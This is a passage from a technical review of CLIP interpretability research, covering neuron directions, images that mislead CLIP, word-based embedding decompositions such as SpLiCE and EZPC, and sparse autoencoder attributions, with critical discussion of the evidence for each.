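A neuron's second-order effect could in principle point in a different direction for every image. In practice, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it with one:

$$\phi(I) \approx x(I)\, r + b$$

Here r is the neuron's direction, x measures how strongly the image activates the neuron, and b is the neuron's average effect. The direction r was computed from the images with the largest effects, as the first principal component of those effects (the direction along which they vary most). Replacing every effect in a layer with this approximation hardly changed accuracy, even though in layer 9 the first component explained only 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects. The remaining variance may matter little for telling ImageNet classes apart, or may partly cancel out across thousands of neurons. For indirect effects the figure was 11.0%, so a single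 direction would describe those much worse.

Since r lies in the same space as the text embeddings, it can be written as a weighted sum of them. The researchers chose the texts greedily, as TEXTSPAN does for attention heads, from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Weights can be negative, which means that the neuron pushes the embedding away from that text. These are some of the top entries for three neurons in layer 9:

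| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; extreme weather; a holiday service |
| 391 | woodworking, cedar, heirloom, *minus* swelling | a wooden sled; a wooden cutting board; beach accessories |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

The photos with the largest effects generally matched the words. For neuron 2914 they included both cars and boats.

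Short lists like these are incomplete, since the researchers needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to the original accuracy. As with the head descriptions, the accuracy test is weak evidence that the texts describe the neurons correctly, because a sum of 128 texts picked from 30,000 can approximate many directions in this model's 512-dimensional space, whatever the texts mean.

A segmentation test gives better evidence for the directions themselves. To find an object in a photo, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the object's name and averaged their activations on each patch. This method correctly classified 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for their earlier method based on attention heads.

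### Predicting which objects will mislead CLIP

If one neuron pushes the embedding towards both "elephant" and "dog", then adding an elephant to a picture of a cat should make CLIP more likely to answer "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to generate misleading images automatically. For a pair of classes, they selected the 100 neurons whose directions were most relevant to choosing between them, then collected the words that those neurons linked to the wrong class, leaving out that class's synonyms.

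A language model wrote scene descriptions that included the true class and several of these words, and an image generator produced images from the descriptions. The researchers discarded images that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one. They then used CLIP to classify the remaining images as one of the two classes, and repeated the experiment three times for each pair.

They compared the results with three other ways of choosing words. One used 100 random neurons, and another used indirect effects in place of second-order effects. The third ignored neurons and took the words whose text embeddings best matched the difference between the two classes. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP:

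| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Across the five pairs, about 10 in 100 images based on second-order effects fooled CLIP, compared with about 2 in 100 based on similar words and fewer than 1 in 100 based on random neurons. The comparison with random neurons matters because any crowded scene might confuse CLIP. The comparison with similar words suggests that the neurons reveal confusions that the text embeddings alone do not.

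The advantage varies by class, however. Dog and deer account for nearly half of all successes, and for bird and frog the gap between 8.0 and 5.0 is small compared with the variation between runs. Most images did not fool CLIP, perhaps partly because the image generator sometimes left out the objects meant to mislead CLIP, or because other neurons pushed towards the right class.

Even at these rates, the successes are better evidence than explanations found after a mistake. With thousands of neurons and 30,000 words, a researcher who starts from a misclassified photo can nearly always find a neuron whose label fits something in the picture, even if that neuron had nothing to do with the error. Here the researchers chose the words before CLIP processed the images, so the predictions could fail, and the baselines show how often similar guesses succeed by chance.

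OpenAI researchers had made a similar prediction for an earlier image classifier. *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a visualisation that suggested the network associated woks with noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of an image then made the network misclassify the image 45% of the time.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that particular objects mislead CLIP than that particular neurons are responsible. Heatmaps showed that the predicted objects contributed most to the wrong answers, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not ablate the selected neurons to see whether the right answers returned. The rates also don't measure how often CLIP makes such mistakes on ordinary photos, where few ships appear with the objects that the neurons link to trucks. The researchers suggest fine-tuning CLIP on the misleading images as a defence, but they had not yet tried it.

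### Are the neurons really tangled?

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. On this view, a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which does little harm if those concepts rarely occur together. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests another possibility, that the network may be representing a single concept that people don't recognise.

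In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known cases. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons. He presents the piece as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

The most famous case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it showed a whole cat's head, including whiskers, as well as a car's chrome, so Goh and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it detected two separate things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new label if he didn't derive it from them. *New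 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an article from the aggregator Head Topics, reports that he later revised the essay to say the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than one type, instead of mixing more unrelated concepts as superposition predicts.

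The evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

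None of these figures is for CLIP. The essay refers to CLIP by citing the 2021 paper, in which Cammarata finds an early version of his own explanation, "recursive generalization". He thinks that a neuron starts by responding to one subject and then comes to respond to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip could have developed this way.

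The vision transformer's neurons can also be read as having a single theme each. Neuron 391 looks like a neuron for wood. Neuron 2914 could represent luxury, since its list includes a yacht, a limousine and a pinstriped suit, although a Bullmastiff's neck folds fit less well. Whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends partly on how hard one looks for a common theme, so the word lists alone aren't enough to decide.

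The misleading images work whether a neuron has one meaning or several. A neuron that detects only V shapes and raises the score for "cat" can cause a mistake on a picture of a pool table. Predicting the failure depends on knowing that the neuron also responds to things outside the class.

Even if neurons were readable, they might also not give a complete explanation. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the 2021 work, notes that CLIP could often recognise photos taken in San Francisco. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and they could not break the concept down into simpler ones such as "California" and "city". They believed CLIP represents it as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

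## Writing an embedding as a short list of words

A concept such as San Francisco may have a direction in CLIP's final embedding even though no single neuron represents it. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) approximate the final embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings, without analyzing the encoder's internal parts. A photo's embedding might be written as 0.6 dog + 0.3 grass, with every other word at zero.

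The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Bhalla and colleagues removed sexually explicit and other unsafe material, as well as entries whose text embeddings were nearly identical. They didn't choose the words for a particular task, so the same list can be used for birds, faces or cars.

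### The gap between image and text embeddings

Like SITH, SpLiCE has to correct for the fact that images and texts occupy separate regions of the space they share. *Hide and Seek* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Each kind of embedding has its own centre μ, and the concept is an offset from that centre:

$$V_{\text{dog, image}} = \mu_{\text{image}} + V_{\text{dog}}, \qquad V_{\text{dog, text}} = \mu_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{dog}}$$

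Zero-shot classification works despite the gap between image and text embeddings because it compares one image with several texts, whose embeddings all share the same centre. Rebuilding an image embedding from word embeddings is harder because the words also have to make up the difference between the image and text centres.

Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescale every vector to length 1. To check that this didn't discard anything useful, they decomposed the average image embedding and found that its top words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general. The correction is approximate. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) points out that subtracting averages lines up the centres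 of the two kinds of embedding but ignores differences in their spread.

### Choosing a few words

Let z be the corrected image embedding and C a matrix with one corrected word embedding per column. SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad w \ge 0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is proportional to the sum of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list and a worse reconstruction. In the main experiments λ was around 0.2 to 0.3, which left 5 to 20 words per image.

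The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning, and CLIP doesn't place opposites in opposite directions. After centring, a word and the same word preceded by "not" had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the lists matched human captions less well.

The method also assumes that the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its contents. To test this, the researchers placed two ImageNet photos in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined embedding as a weighted sum of the two photos' separate embeddings. The weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the fitted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding. CLIP embeddings are therefore only roughly additive, even for two photos that don't overlap.

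### From words to a score

A word list shows what is present in the embedding. To find out what contributes to a prediction, it has to be combined with a classifier. For a linear probe with weight vector v, the score (leaving out a constant) splits into

$$v \cdot z = \sum_j w_j\,(v \cdot c_j) + v \cdot r$$

where c_j is the embedding of word j and r is the part of z that the words fail to rebuild. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a positive score means "sheep" and a negative one means "dog":

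| Part of the embedding | Amount | Probe's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| grass | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| Both words | | | −0.3 (dog) |
| Everything else | | | +0.5 |
| Full embedding | | | +0.2 (sheep) |

The developer can see from the +3 that the probe has learned to treat grass as evidence for sheep. But the two words alone would give the prediction "dog". The probe predicts "sheep" because of the remainder, the part of the embedding that the list leaves out. If the two words and the remainder are all at right angles to one another, the words account for only 45% of the embedding's squared length (0.36 + 0.09), and the remainder accounts for the other 55%.

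A developer can avoid the mismatch by running the classifier on the rebuilt embedding instead of the original. The words then explain the whole score, but the classifier can't use any information the words leave out.

### How much accuracy the words keep

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10 (ten common object classes). It fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397 (scenes), from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 (objects), and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007 (objects). Real words preserved much more accuracy than random vectors did, which is evidence that the accuracy doesn't come only from having enough vectors to span the embedding space.

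The rebuilt embeddings did much worse on cosine similarity with the originals, often no better than embeddings built from random vectors. The researchers suggest this is because CLIP also encodes a lot of information that isn't part of an image's meaning and that words don't capture. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier can recover compression settings from some CLIP-type embeddings. But information that doesn't matter for zero-shot classification could still matter for a linear probe.

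### Finding and removing a cue

The most convincing use of SpLiCE is to summarise a dataset by averaging the word lists within each class. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common entries for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues confirmed this bias by looking through the 600 photos in the "woman" class, where they found at least 70 of women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed.

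A surprising word may reflect CLIP rather than the photos. "Doll" was the seventh most common word for ImageNet's "kimono" class, although all the images showed real people. The researchers suggest that the association comes from CLIP or its training captions. An unexpected word is therefore a reason to check the images.

SpLiCE can also help find the Waterbirds shortcut even when the user doesn't already know about it. In the training photos, "bamboo" had the highest average weight of any word for landbirds, at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the more balanced test set, the averages were 0.010 and 0.008. Anyone comparing these lists would have reason to suspect the background. Bhalla and colleagues then set "bamboo", "forest" and related words to zero in a probe trained on the word weights. The probe's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while its accuracy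 on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. They did not report results for birds on water.

They also tested how selective such an edit is on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, by removing "glasses" and "eyewear":

| Classifier on word-based embeddings | Gender | Wearing glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97% | 88% |
| Zero-shot, glasses removed | 96% | 69% |
| Linear probe | 89% | 88% |
| Linear probe, glasses removed | 85% | 59% |

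The edit mostly affected the intended concept, although the probe's score on gender also fell by four points. The edit works only for a classifier that uses the word-based version of the embedding. A classifier that uses the original embedding could still detect glasses from information the words don't capture.

### Splitting a zero-shot score into concept products

SpLiCE solves a separate regression for every image. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, instead learn a single matrix A that maps both images and class names into a space with one dimension per concept. Their method is called EZPC. If v is the image embedding and t_k the text embedding of class k, the score becomes

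$$(vA)\cdot(t_kA) = \sum_{j} (vA)_j\,(t_kA)_j$$

Each term is the image's activation for concept j multiplied by the class's activation for it. If a photo has an activation of 0.5 for "red feathers" and the class "cardinal" has 0.4, the concept adds 0.2 to the score for "cardinal".

The concepts are phrases that the language model GPT-3 wrote from the class names, 4,751 of them for ImageNet. Training leaves CLIP frozen and starts with the phrases' text embeddings as the columns of A. It then balances keeping each column close to its phrase against keeping the class probabilities close to CLIP's.

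Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested it on all of them, using a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The accuracies below are harmonic means of the results on the training classes and the held-out ones:

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE | EZPC picks the same class as CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.0% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 38.9% | 92.9% |
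| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% | 84.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 72.4% |

SpLiCE does far worse here than in its own paper. Ozdemir and colleagues used a different CLIP model and ran SpLiCE with its default settings. The vocabulary probably matters too, because few bird species have names made of one or two common words. Bhalla and colleagues found that adding the class names to the vocabulary helped considerably on ImageNet. EZPC has an advantage in this respect, since its concepts were written for the classes.

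The last column matters more for finding failures. On ImageNet, EZPC is five points less accurate than CLIP, but it picks a different class for more than a quarter of the photos. The paper calls the explanations faithful by construction because the concept products add up exactly to EZPC's score. However, they are faithful to EZPC, which is a substitute for CLIP. A developer who wants to know why CLIP misclassified a photo should first check that EZPC made the same mistake.

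To test whether the top concepts matter, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten largest products from the score for each of 5,000 ImageNet-100 photos. The predicted class changed for 16.9% of the photos, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. This gives little support to their claim that CLIP causally uses these concepts, because the experiment changed EZPC's sum without changing CLIP, and subtracting the largest terms of a sum is bound to change it more than subtracting random ones. The prediction stayed the same for the other 83% of the photos, so the ten displayed concepts are usually not decisive. On average, 490 concepts were active per image.

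The labels have problems too. A hammock was among the top concepts for a photo of the sea with no hammock in it. This can happen because the class's factor in each product is the same for every image, so a concept that strongly suits the class can rank highly even when the image activates it only moderately. "A pack of dholes" (a kind of wild dog) was among the top concepts for cardinals.

After training, the columns of A had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the phrases they started from. The paper concludes from this that the columns kept their meaning, but the evidence is weak because the text embeddings of two different phrases had an average similarity of 0.69. Giving more weight to matching CLIP's probabilities made EZPC more accurate but added more unrelated concepts to its explanations.

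### A cue that is not on the list

Like TEXTSPAN, both methods can use only terms that someone has listed. If a probe recognises sheep photos by their file compression and the vocabulary has no good word for this, the cue might end up in the remainder, where the developer would at least see a large reconstruction error. Or the methods might describe it as "vintage" or "countryside", and the developer would look for the wrong problem.

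Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, prove a lower limit on the reconstruction error of a fixed vocabulary. If A now stands for a matrix of image embeddings and W for the matrix of word directions, then for any weights Z

$$\lVert A - ZW^{\top}\rVert_F \;\ge\; \sigma_k(Z^{*})\,\delta$$

Here δ is the distance between the true concept directions and the closest directions that combinations of word vectors can produce, and σ_k(Z*) reflects how much the true concepts vary across the images. The error is unavoidable if δ is above zero. But 15,000 word vectors in a 512-dimensional space will normally span all of it, so every direction is a combination of word vectors and δ is zero. Consistent with this, SpLiCE recovered CLIP's full zero-shot accuracy when Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words per image.

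With a large vocabulary, the more serious worry is renaming, where a combination of other words stands in for a missing cue. This need not cause any visible error. Requiring short lists of positive weights makes renaming harder but doesn't prevent it. Gentile and colleagues point out that a method whose pool lacks the right concept has to pick a more generic one or combine several that fit less well. They give the example of unsafe content. CLIP has directions for nudity and violence, but SpLiCE's vocabulary leaves out the words for them. Bhalla and colleagues note that nouns dominate SpLiCE's lists, possibly because "lemon" is a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit". A classifier that relies on the colour yellow could therefore appear to rely on lemons.

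Adding words to the vocabulary helps with cues that someone can think of or that captions mention. Bhalla and colleagues say that users can extend the vocabulary for their own task, and Gentile and colleagues use a pool of more than a million concepts. But CLIP may not match an added word to images well. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that CLIP retrieves images less accurately for abstract concepts and for concepts that are rare in web data. A larger vocabulary also gives the regression more ways to describe the same vector.

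Some recent methods use shorter lists instead. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), a language model writes 25 concepts for each class. Such lists are easier to read, but a language model is unlikely to suggest concepts with no obvious link to the class, such as file compression for sheep.

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) introduces a newer alternative to SpLiCE. The paper acknowledges that some concepts will be missing or hard to put into words, and leaves for future work the part of the embedding that concepts can't express. It does not claim a formal causal relation between its concepts and the model's behaviour.

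### Finding the axes before the names

Zhao and colleagues instead find the directions in the data first and name them afterwards. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with methods that learn one.

They begin by testing whether there is anything to find. If the embeddings were structureless noise, no direction would be special, and rotating each data point at random would leave the overall distribution unchanged. If the embeddings encode concepts, the points should cluster along certain directions, and random rotations should destroy the pattern. The test works as follows:

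1. Embed many images and compute the main directions of variation with a singular value decomposition.
2. Measure how far the images' coordinates along these directions depart from a normal distribution.
3. Rotate each image's coordinates by a different random amount, measure again, and repeat many times.
4. Compare the original measurement with the ones from the rotated data.

The original measurement was far outside the range of the rotated ones for ImageNet photos, but not for images of pure noise (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on the two statistics). This rules out all the directions being artefacts of noise, but it doesn't show that each direction corresponds to one concept, or that people would recognise it.

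"Rotation" here means a change of axes in the embedding space. The test doesn't rotate any images, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's embedding stays the same when an image is rotated.

The next step is to choose the axes. A singular value decomposition gives directions that capture a lot of variation but often mix several themes. Varimax, a technique from the statistics of psychological tests, rotates the axes together so that each image has large coordinates on a few of them and small ones on the rest. Suppose two photos have coordinates (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to (1, 0) and (0, −1), so each photo now lies on a single axis. The rotation keeps the distance between the photos the same and loses no information.

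Zhao and colleagues then name each axis with the text descriptions that score highest on it. One axis grouped photos of butterflies feeding on flowers, while a comparable direction had mixed furniture with animals before they turned the axes. Their reconstructions were also much closer to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's with a similar number of concepts.

On Waterbirds, they kept 50 axes and removed the ones whose descriptions shared a background but not a type of bird. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 axes gave 39.0%, so nearly all the gain came from removing the background axes. On CelebA, where they treated glasses as a misleading cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

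This partly answers the objection, because a cue that nobody listed can still get its own axis, and a developer can look at the photos that score highest on it. But the automatic names come from a fixed pool of descriptions, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so an axis for compression could get a misleading label. A cue may also be missing from the 50 axes if it accounts for little of the variation between images. For Waterbirds, the researchers wrote descriptions that named the backgrounds, so they again knew which shortcut to look for.

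### What prompt learning changes

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, show that a word list can be hard to interpret when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from labelled images, without changing the encoders. The learned vectors usually improve accuracy but need not correspond to any words, so Kamiya and colleagues used SpLiCE to decompose each class's text embedding before and after learning.

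They trained prompts on 11 datasets with 16 images per class. On average, only 1.6 of a class's top ten words stayed in the top ten after training, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. The largest change was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose by 60.3 points. For its class "annual crop land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it.

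It seems unlikely that moving closer to a baseball player improved the prompt. The learned embedding may have moved towards some property of satellite images that the 10,000-word vocabulary doesn't cover, so the regression described it with unrelated words. Kamiya and colleagues mention the vocabulary's limited coverage of satellite terms as a possible factor. They also warn that words with similar embeddings can replace one another in the solution, so some of the change in the word lists may come from the regression and not from the prompt. They didn't measure how much the lists change when the prompt barely does, which would have helped to separate these two causes.

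The top ten words are also only a small part of the description. The learned prompts needed about 450 words to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original embedding, and the researchers did not test how well the top ten alone preserve the embedding or its predictions.

Datasets with larger changes in their word lists tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. Kamiya and colleagues call this result exploratory because it rests on 11 datasets and EuroSAT may account for much of it. They also note that they ran no intervention test. They did not remove "baseman" from the learned embedding, or restore "farmland", to see whether accuracy on crop land changed, so we don't know whether either word contributed to the improvement.

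## Attributing predictions to sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns directions from a large set of embeddings. As with the Varimax axes, researchers name the directions only after finding them. Dreyer and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, calculated how much each learned feature raised or lowered individual scores, and used the results to search for failures.

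### How an SAE splits a vector

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) writes out the widely used top-k version. For a vector x taken from the image encoder,

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$$

The encoder matrix W_enc produces one number for every feature in the dictionary. The top-k rule keeps the k largest numbers and sets all the others to zero. If k is 2 and the encoder produces 5.1, 0.4, 3.2 and 0.9, the activations a are 5.1, 0, 3.2 and 0. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's direction v, adds the results together, and adds a learned constant vector b. Training adjusts the two matrices and b so that the rebuilt vector is as close as possible to the original. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error ε, so that

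$$x = \sum_{j} a_j v_j + b + \varepsilon$$

The SAE has to reconstruct each image's embedding from a few directions, so training favours directions for things that recur across many images. The training objective doesn't require these things to be recognisable to a person.

Dreyer and colleagues trained SAEs with 30,000 features and k = 64 on the ImageNet training photos. They took x from the class token after the last transformer layer, before the final LayerNorm and projection. In ViT-L/14 this vector has 1,024 numbers, so the 30,000 directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and many overlap. After discarding features with fewer than 20 non-zero activations, they had 17,455 left for that model.

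Dreyer and colleagues keep b and ε in the sum, so they explain CLIP's own score, whereas EZPC's concept products explain a substitute for it. But if a prediction is mostly due to ε, the features can't explain it.

### Names from the most activating images

A new SAE feature is only a number and a direction. To name one, Dreyer and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Collect the images on which the feature is most active.
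2. Embed them with MobileCLIP-S2, a smaller CLIP-type model, and average the embeddings.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the text embedding of each candidate label. For ordinary photos, the candidates are the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of categories than the usual 1,000.
4. Subtract the average's similarity to an empty prompt, and choose the label with the highest result.

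A label can be wrong because the images that activate a feature most strongly suggest a narrower meaning than the feature has, as with the Donald Trump neuron. If every top image shows a husky in the snow, the method may assign the label "husky" to a feature that responds to snow. Dreyer and colleagues also acknowledge that MobileCLIP-S2 may have spurious correlations of its own, in which case one CLIP-type model's mistakes affect the explanation of another.

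The researchers scored each feature's interpretability by how similar its top images look to one another, and most features scored low. Features with stronger top activations tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.75, so the features most likely to affect a prediction are also easier to interpret on average. The dictionary is still much richer than one from principal component analysis, with 5,363 different labels for the SAE features compared with fewer than 500 for the principal components.

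Comparisons with raw neurons also favour SAEs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a blind test in which people rated features and neurons from vision transformers. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the SAE features more interpretable in every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a measure based on a large user study, and likewise reports that SAE features in CLIP come closer than its neurons to having a single meaning. These tests show that people can recognise a common theme in a feature's top images, but not how the feature affects a prediction.

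### Activation times gradient

Dreyer and colleagues estimate a feature's contribution to a score by multiplying its activation by the score's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the activation. This is a form of *attribution patching*, a technique from research on language models. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features.

Leaving out the LayerNorm and projection, the score is the cosine similarity

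$$y = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where t is the text embedding. Raising a_j slightly moves x along v_j, which changes both the dot product x · t and the length of x. The quotient rule combines the two effects, and multiplying by a_j gives the attribution:

$$R_j = a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\frac{v_j\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert} - y\,\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

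The directions v_j have length 1, so the first term in the bracket is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the text. This term is the *Logit Lens* score, a popular way of guessing what a component does by treating it as the whole embedding. It doesn't depend on the image or on how active the feature is. The second term accounts for the feature also making x longer, which lowers the cosine similarity if the feature doesn't point towards the text.

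If an image has two features at right angles, with activations 3 and 4, the image vector (3, 4) has length 5. Its score with a text vector that points along the first feature is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Feature | Activation | Logit Lens | Activation × gradient | Score with feature minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | +0.384 | +0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |

The first feature's attribution is 3/5 × (1 − 0.6 × 3/5) = 0.384, and the second's is 4/5 × (0 − 0.6 × 4/5) = −0.384. Deleting the second feature would leave a vector that points in the same direction as the text and raise the score from 0.6 to 1, so the feature does lower the score. The Logit Lens doesn't show this, because it assigns 0 to any feature whose direction is at right angles to the text, however active the feature is.

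The two attributions sum to zero because scaling all the parts of x together doesn't change the score. Doubling every activation doubles the length of x but keeps its direction, so the cosine similarity stays at 0.6. In CLIP, the sum also includes the attributions of b and ε, and it is still zero if we ignore the small constant that the final LayerNorm adds. A feature with an attribution of 0.02 on a score of 0.25 therefore doesn't account for 8% of the score.

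A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so an attribution based on it can have the wrong sign for deleting a feature, which can be a large change. For example, if the activations are 4 and 1 and the text vector is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.92. The first feature gets an attribution of −0.09 because it is already larger relative to the second feature in the image than in the text, so reducing it slightly would raise the score. But deleting it entirely would lower the score to 0.6. This kind of error is less likely with real CLIP scores, which are much lower. When y is small, the correction is small too, and the sign mostly depends on whether the feature points towards the text.

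At the last layer, a developer can check for such errors with little computation by deleting each active feature and measuring the exact effect. Only 64 features are active, and each deletion requires rerunning only a LayerNorm, a projection and a cosine similarity. The gradient saves more time in earlier layers, where each deletion means rerunning the rest of the encoder, but its accuracy is less certain there. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced features through all the layers and found that gradients in vision transformers are noisy. For CLIP, features selected with ordinary gradients reproduced 52.2% of the model's behaviour on the paper's faithfulness measure, compared with 82.3% for corrected gradients and 27.0% for random selection.

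Attributions to SAE features can also help locate a cue in the image. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) used gradients projected onto SAE features to adjust a heatmap method patch by patch. This made the heatmaps more faithful for both models tested, one of them a ViT-B/32 CLIP.

### Deleting and restoring features

Dreyer and colleagues tested the attributions by changing the activations and recomputing the score. In the *deletion* test, they set an image's ten most relevant features to zero one at a time, from most to least relevant. If the ranking is good, the similarity to the correct class name should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The *insertion* test starts with every feature at zero and restores them in order of relevance, and a larger area is better. They ran both tests on 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Another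 deletion test ranked features by their average attribution over a class and deleted the same features from all images in that class.

They compared activation times gradient with five other rankings:

- the Logit Lens
- the Logit Lens multiplied by the activation
- the activation alone
- Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between zero and the actual activations
- a random order of the active features

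According to the paper's main text, activation times gradient gave the largest drop in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion, but the results in the appendix support a weaker claim. In deletion, activation times Logit Lens worked about as well as activation times gradient, and Integrated Gradients generally did best when many features were deleted. On ViT-L/14, activation times Logit Lens and Integrated Gradients had areas under the curve between 16.6 and 17.7 in the deletion tests, compared with 20.0 for the Logit Lens alone and over 25 for a random order. It makes sense that activation times gradient and activation times Logit Lens performed similarly, because their formulas differ mainly by the correction, which is small when scores are low.

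In insertion, activation times Logit Lens often did worse than the gradient-based methods. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that alignment with the text matters more than activation strength when few features are present. In the two-feature example, restoring only the first feature gives a score of 1, well above the original 0.6. A ranking can therefore do well in insertion by picking features that align with the text, even if the resulting score is far from the original score it is supposed to explain.

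The choice of reference images also mattered. When the researchers averaged attributions over 500 random images instead of images of the class, every method that depends on reference images got much worse, and the Logit Lens did best. An average over random photos gives little information about which features matter for a class such as beavers. The evidence favours the gradient over the plain Logit Lens for explaining individual images, but the gradient isn't the best choice in every setting.

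### Two alarms for unexpected features

An attribution lists the features that contributed to a score, but someone still has to decide which contributions are suspicious. With thousands of features and 1,000 classes, nobody can read every list, so Dreyer and colleagues propose two automatic ways to flag suspicious contributions.

The *label-match alarm* flags a feature that is highly relevant but matches none of the expected labels well. It can therefore reveal cues missing from the vocabulary, which SpLiCE may list under another name. Using the ImageNet-21k class names as expected labels, the researchers found features for clip art, game renderings, maps of US states, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0".

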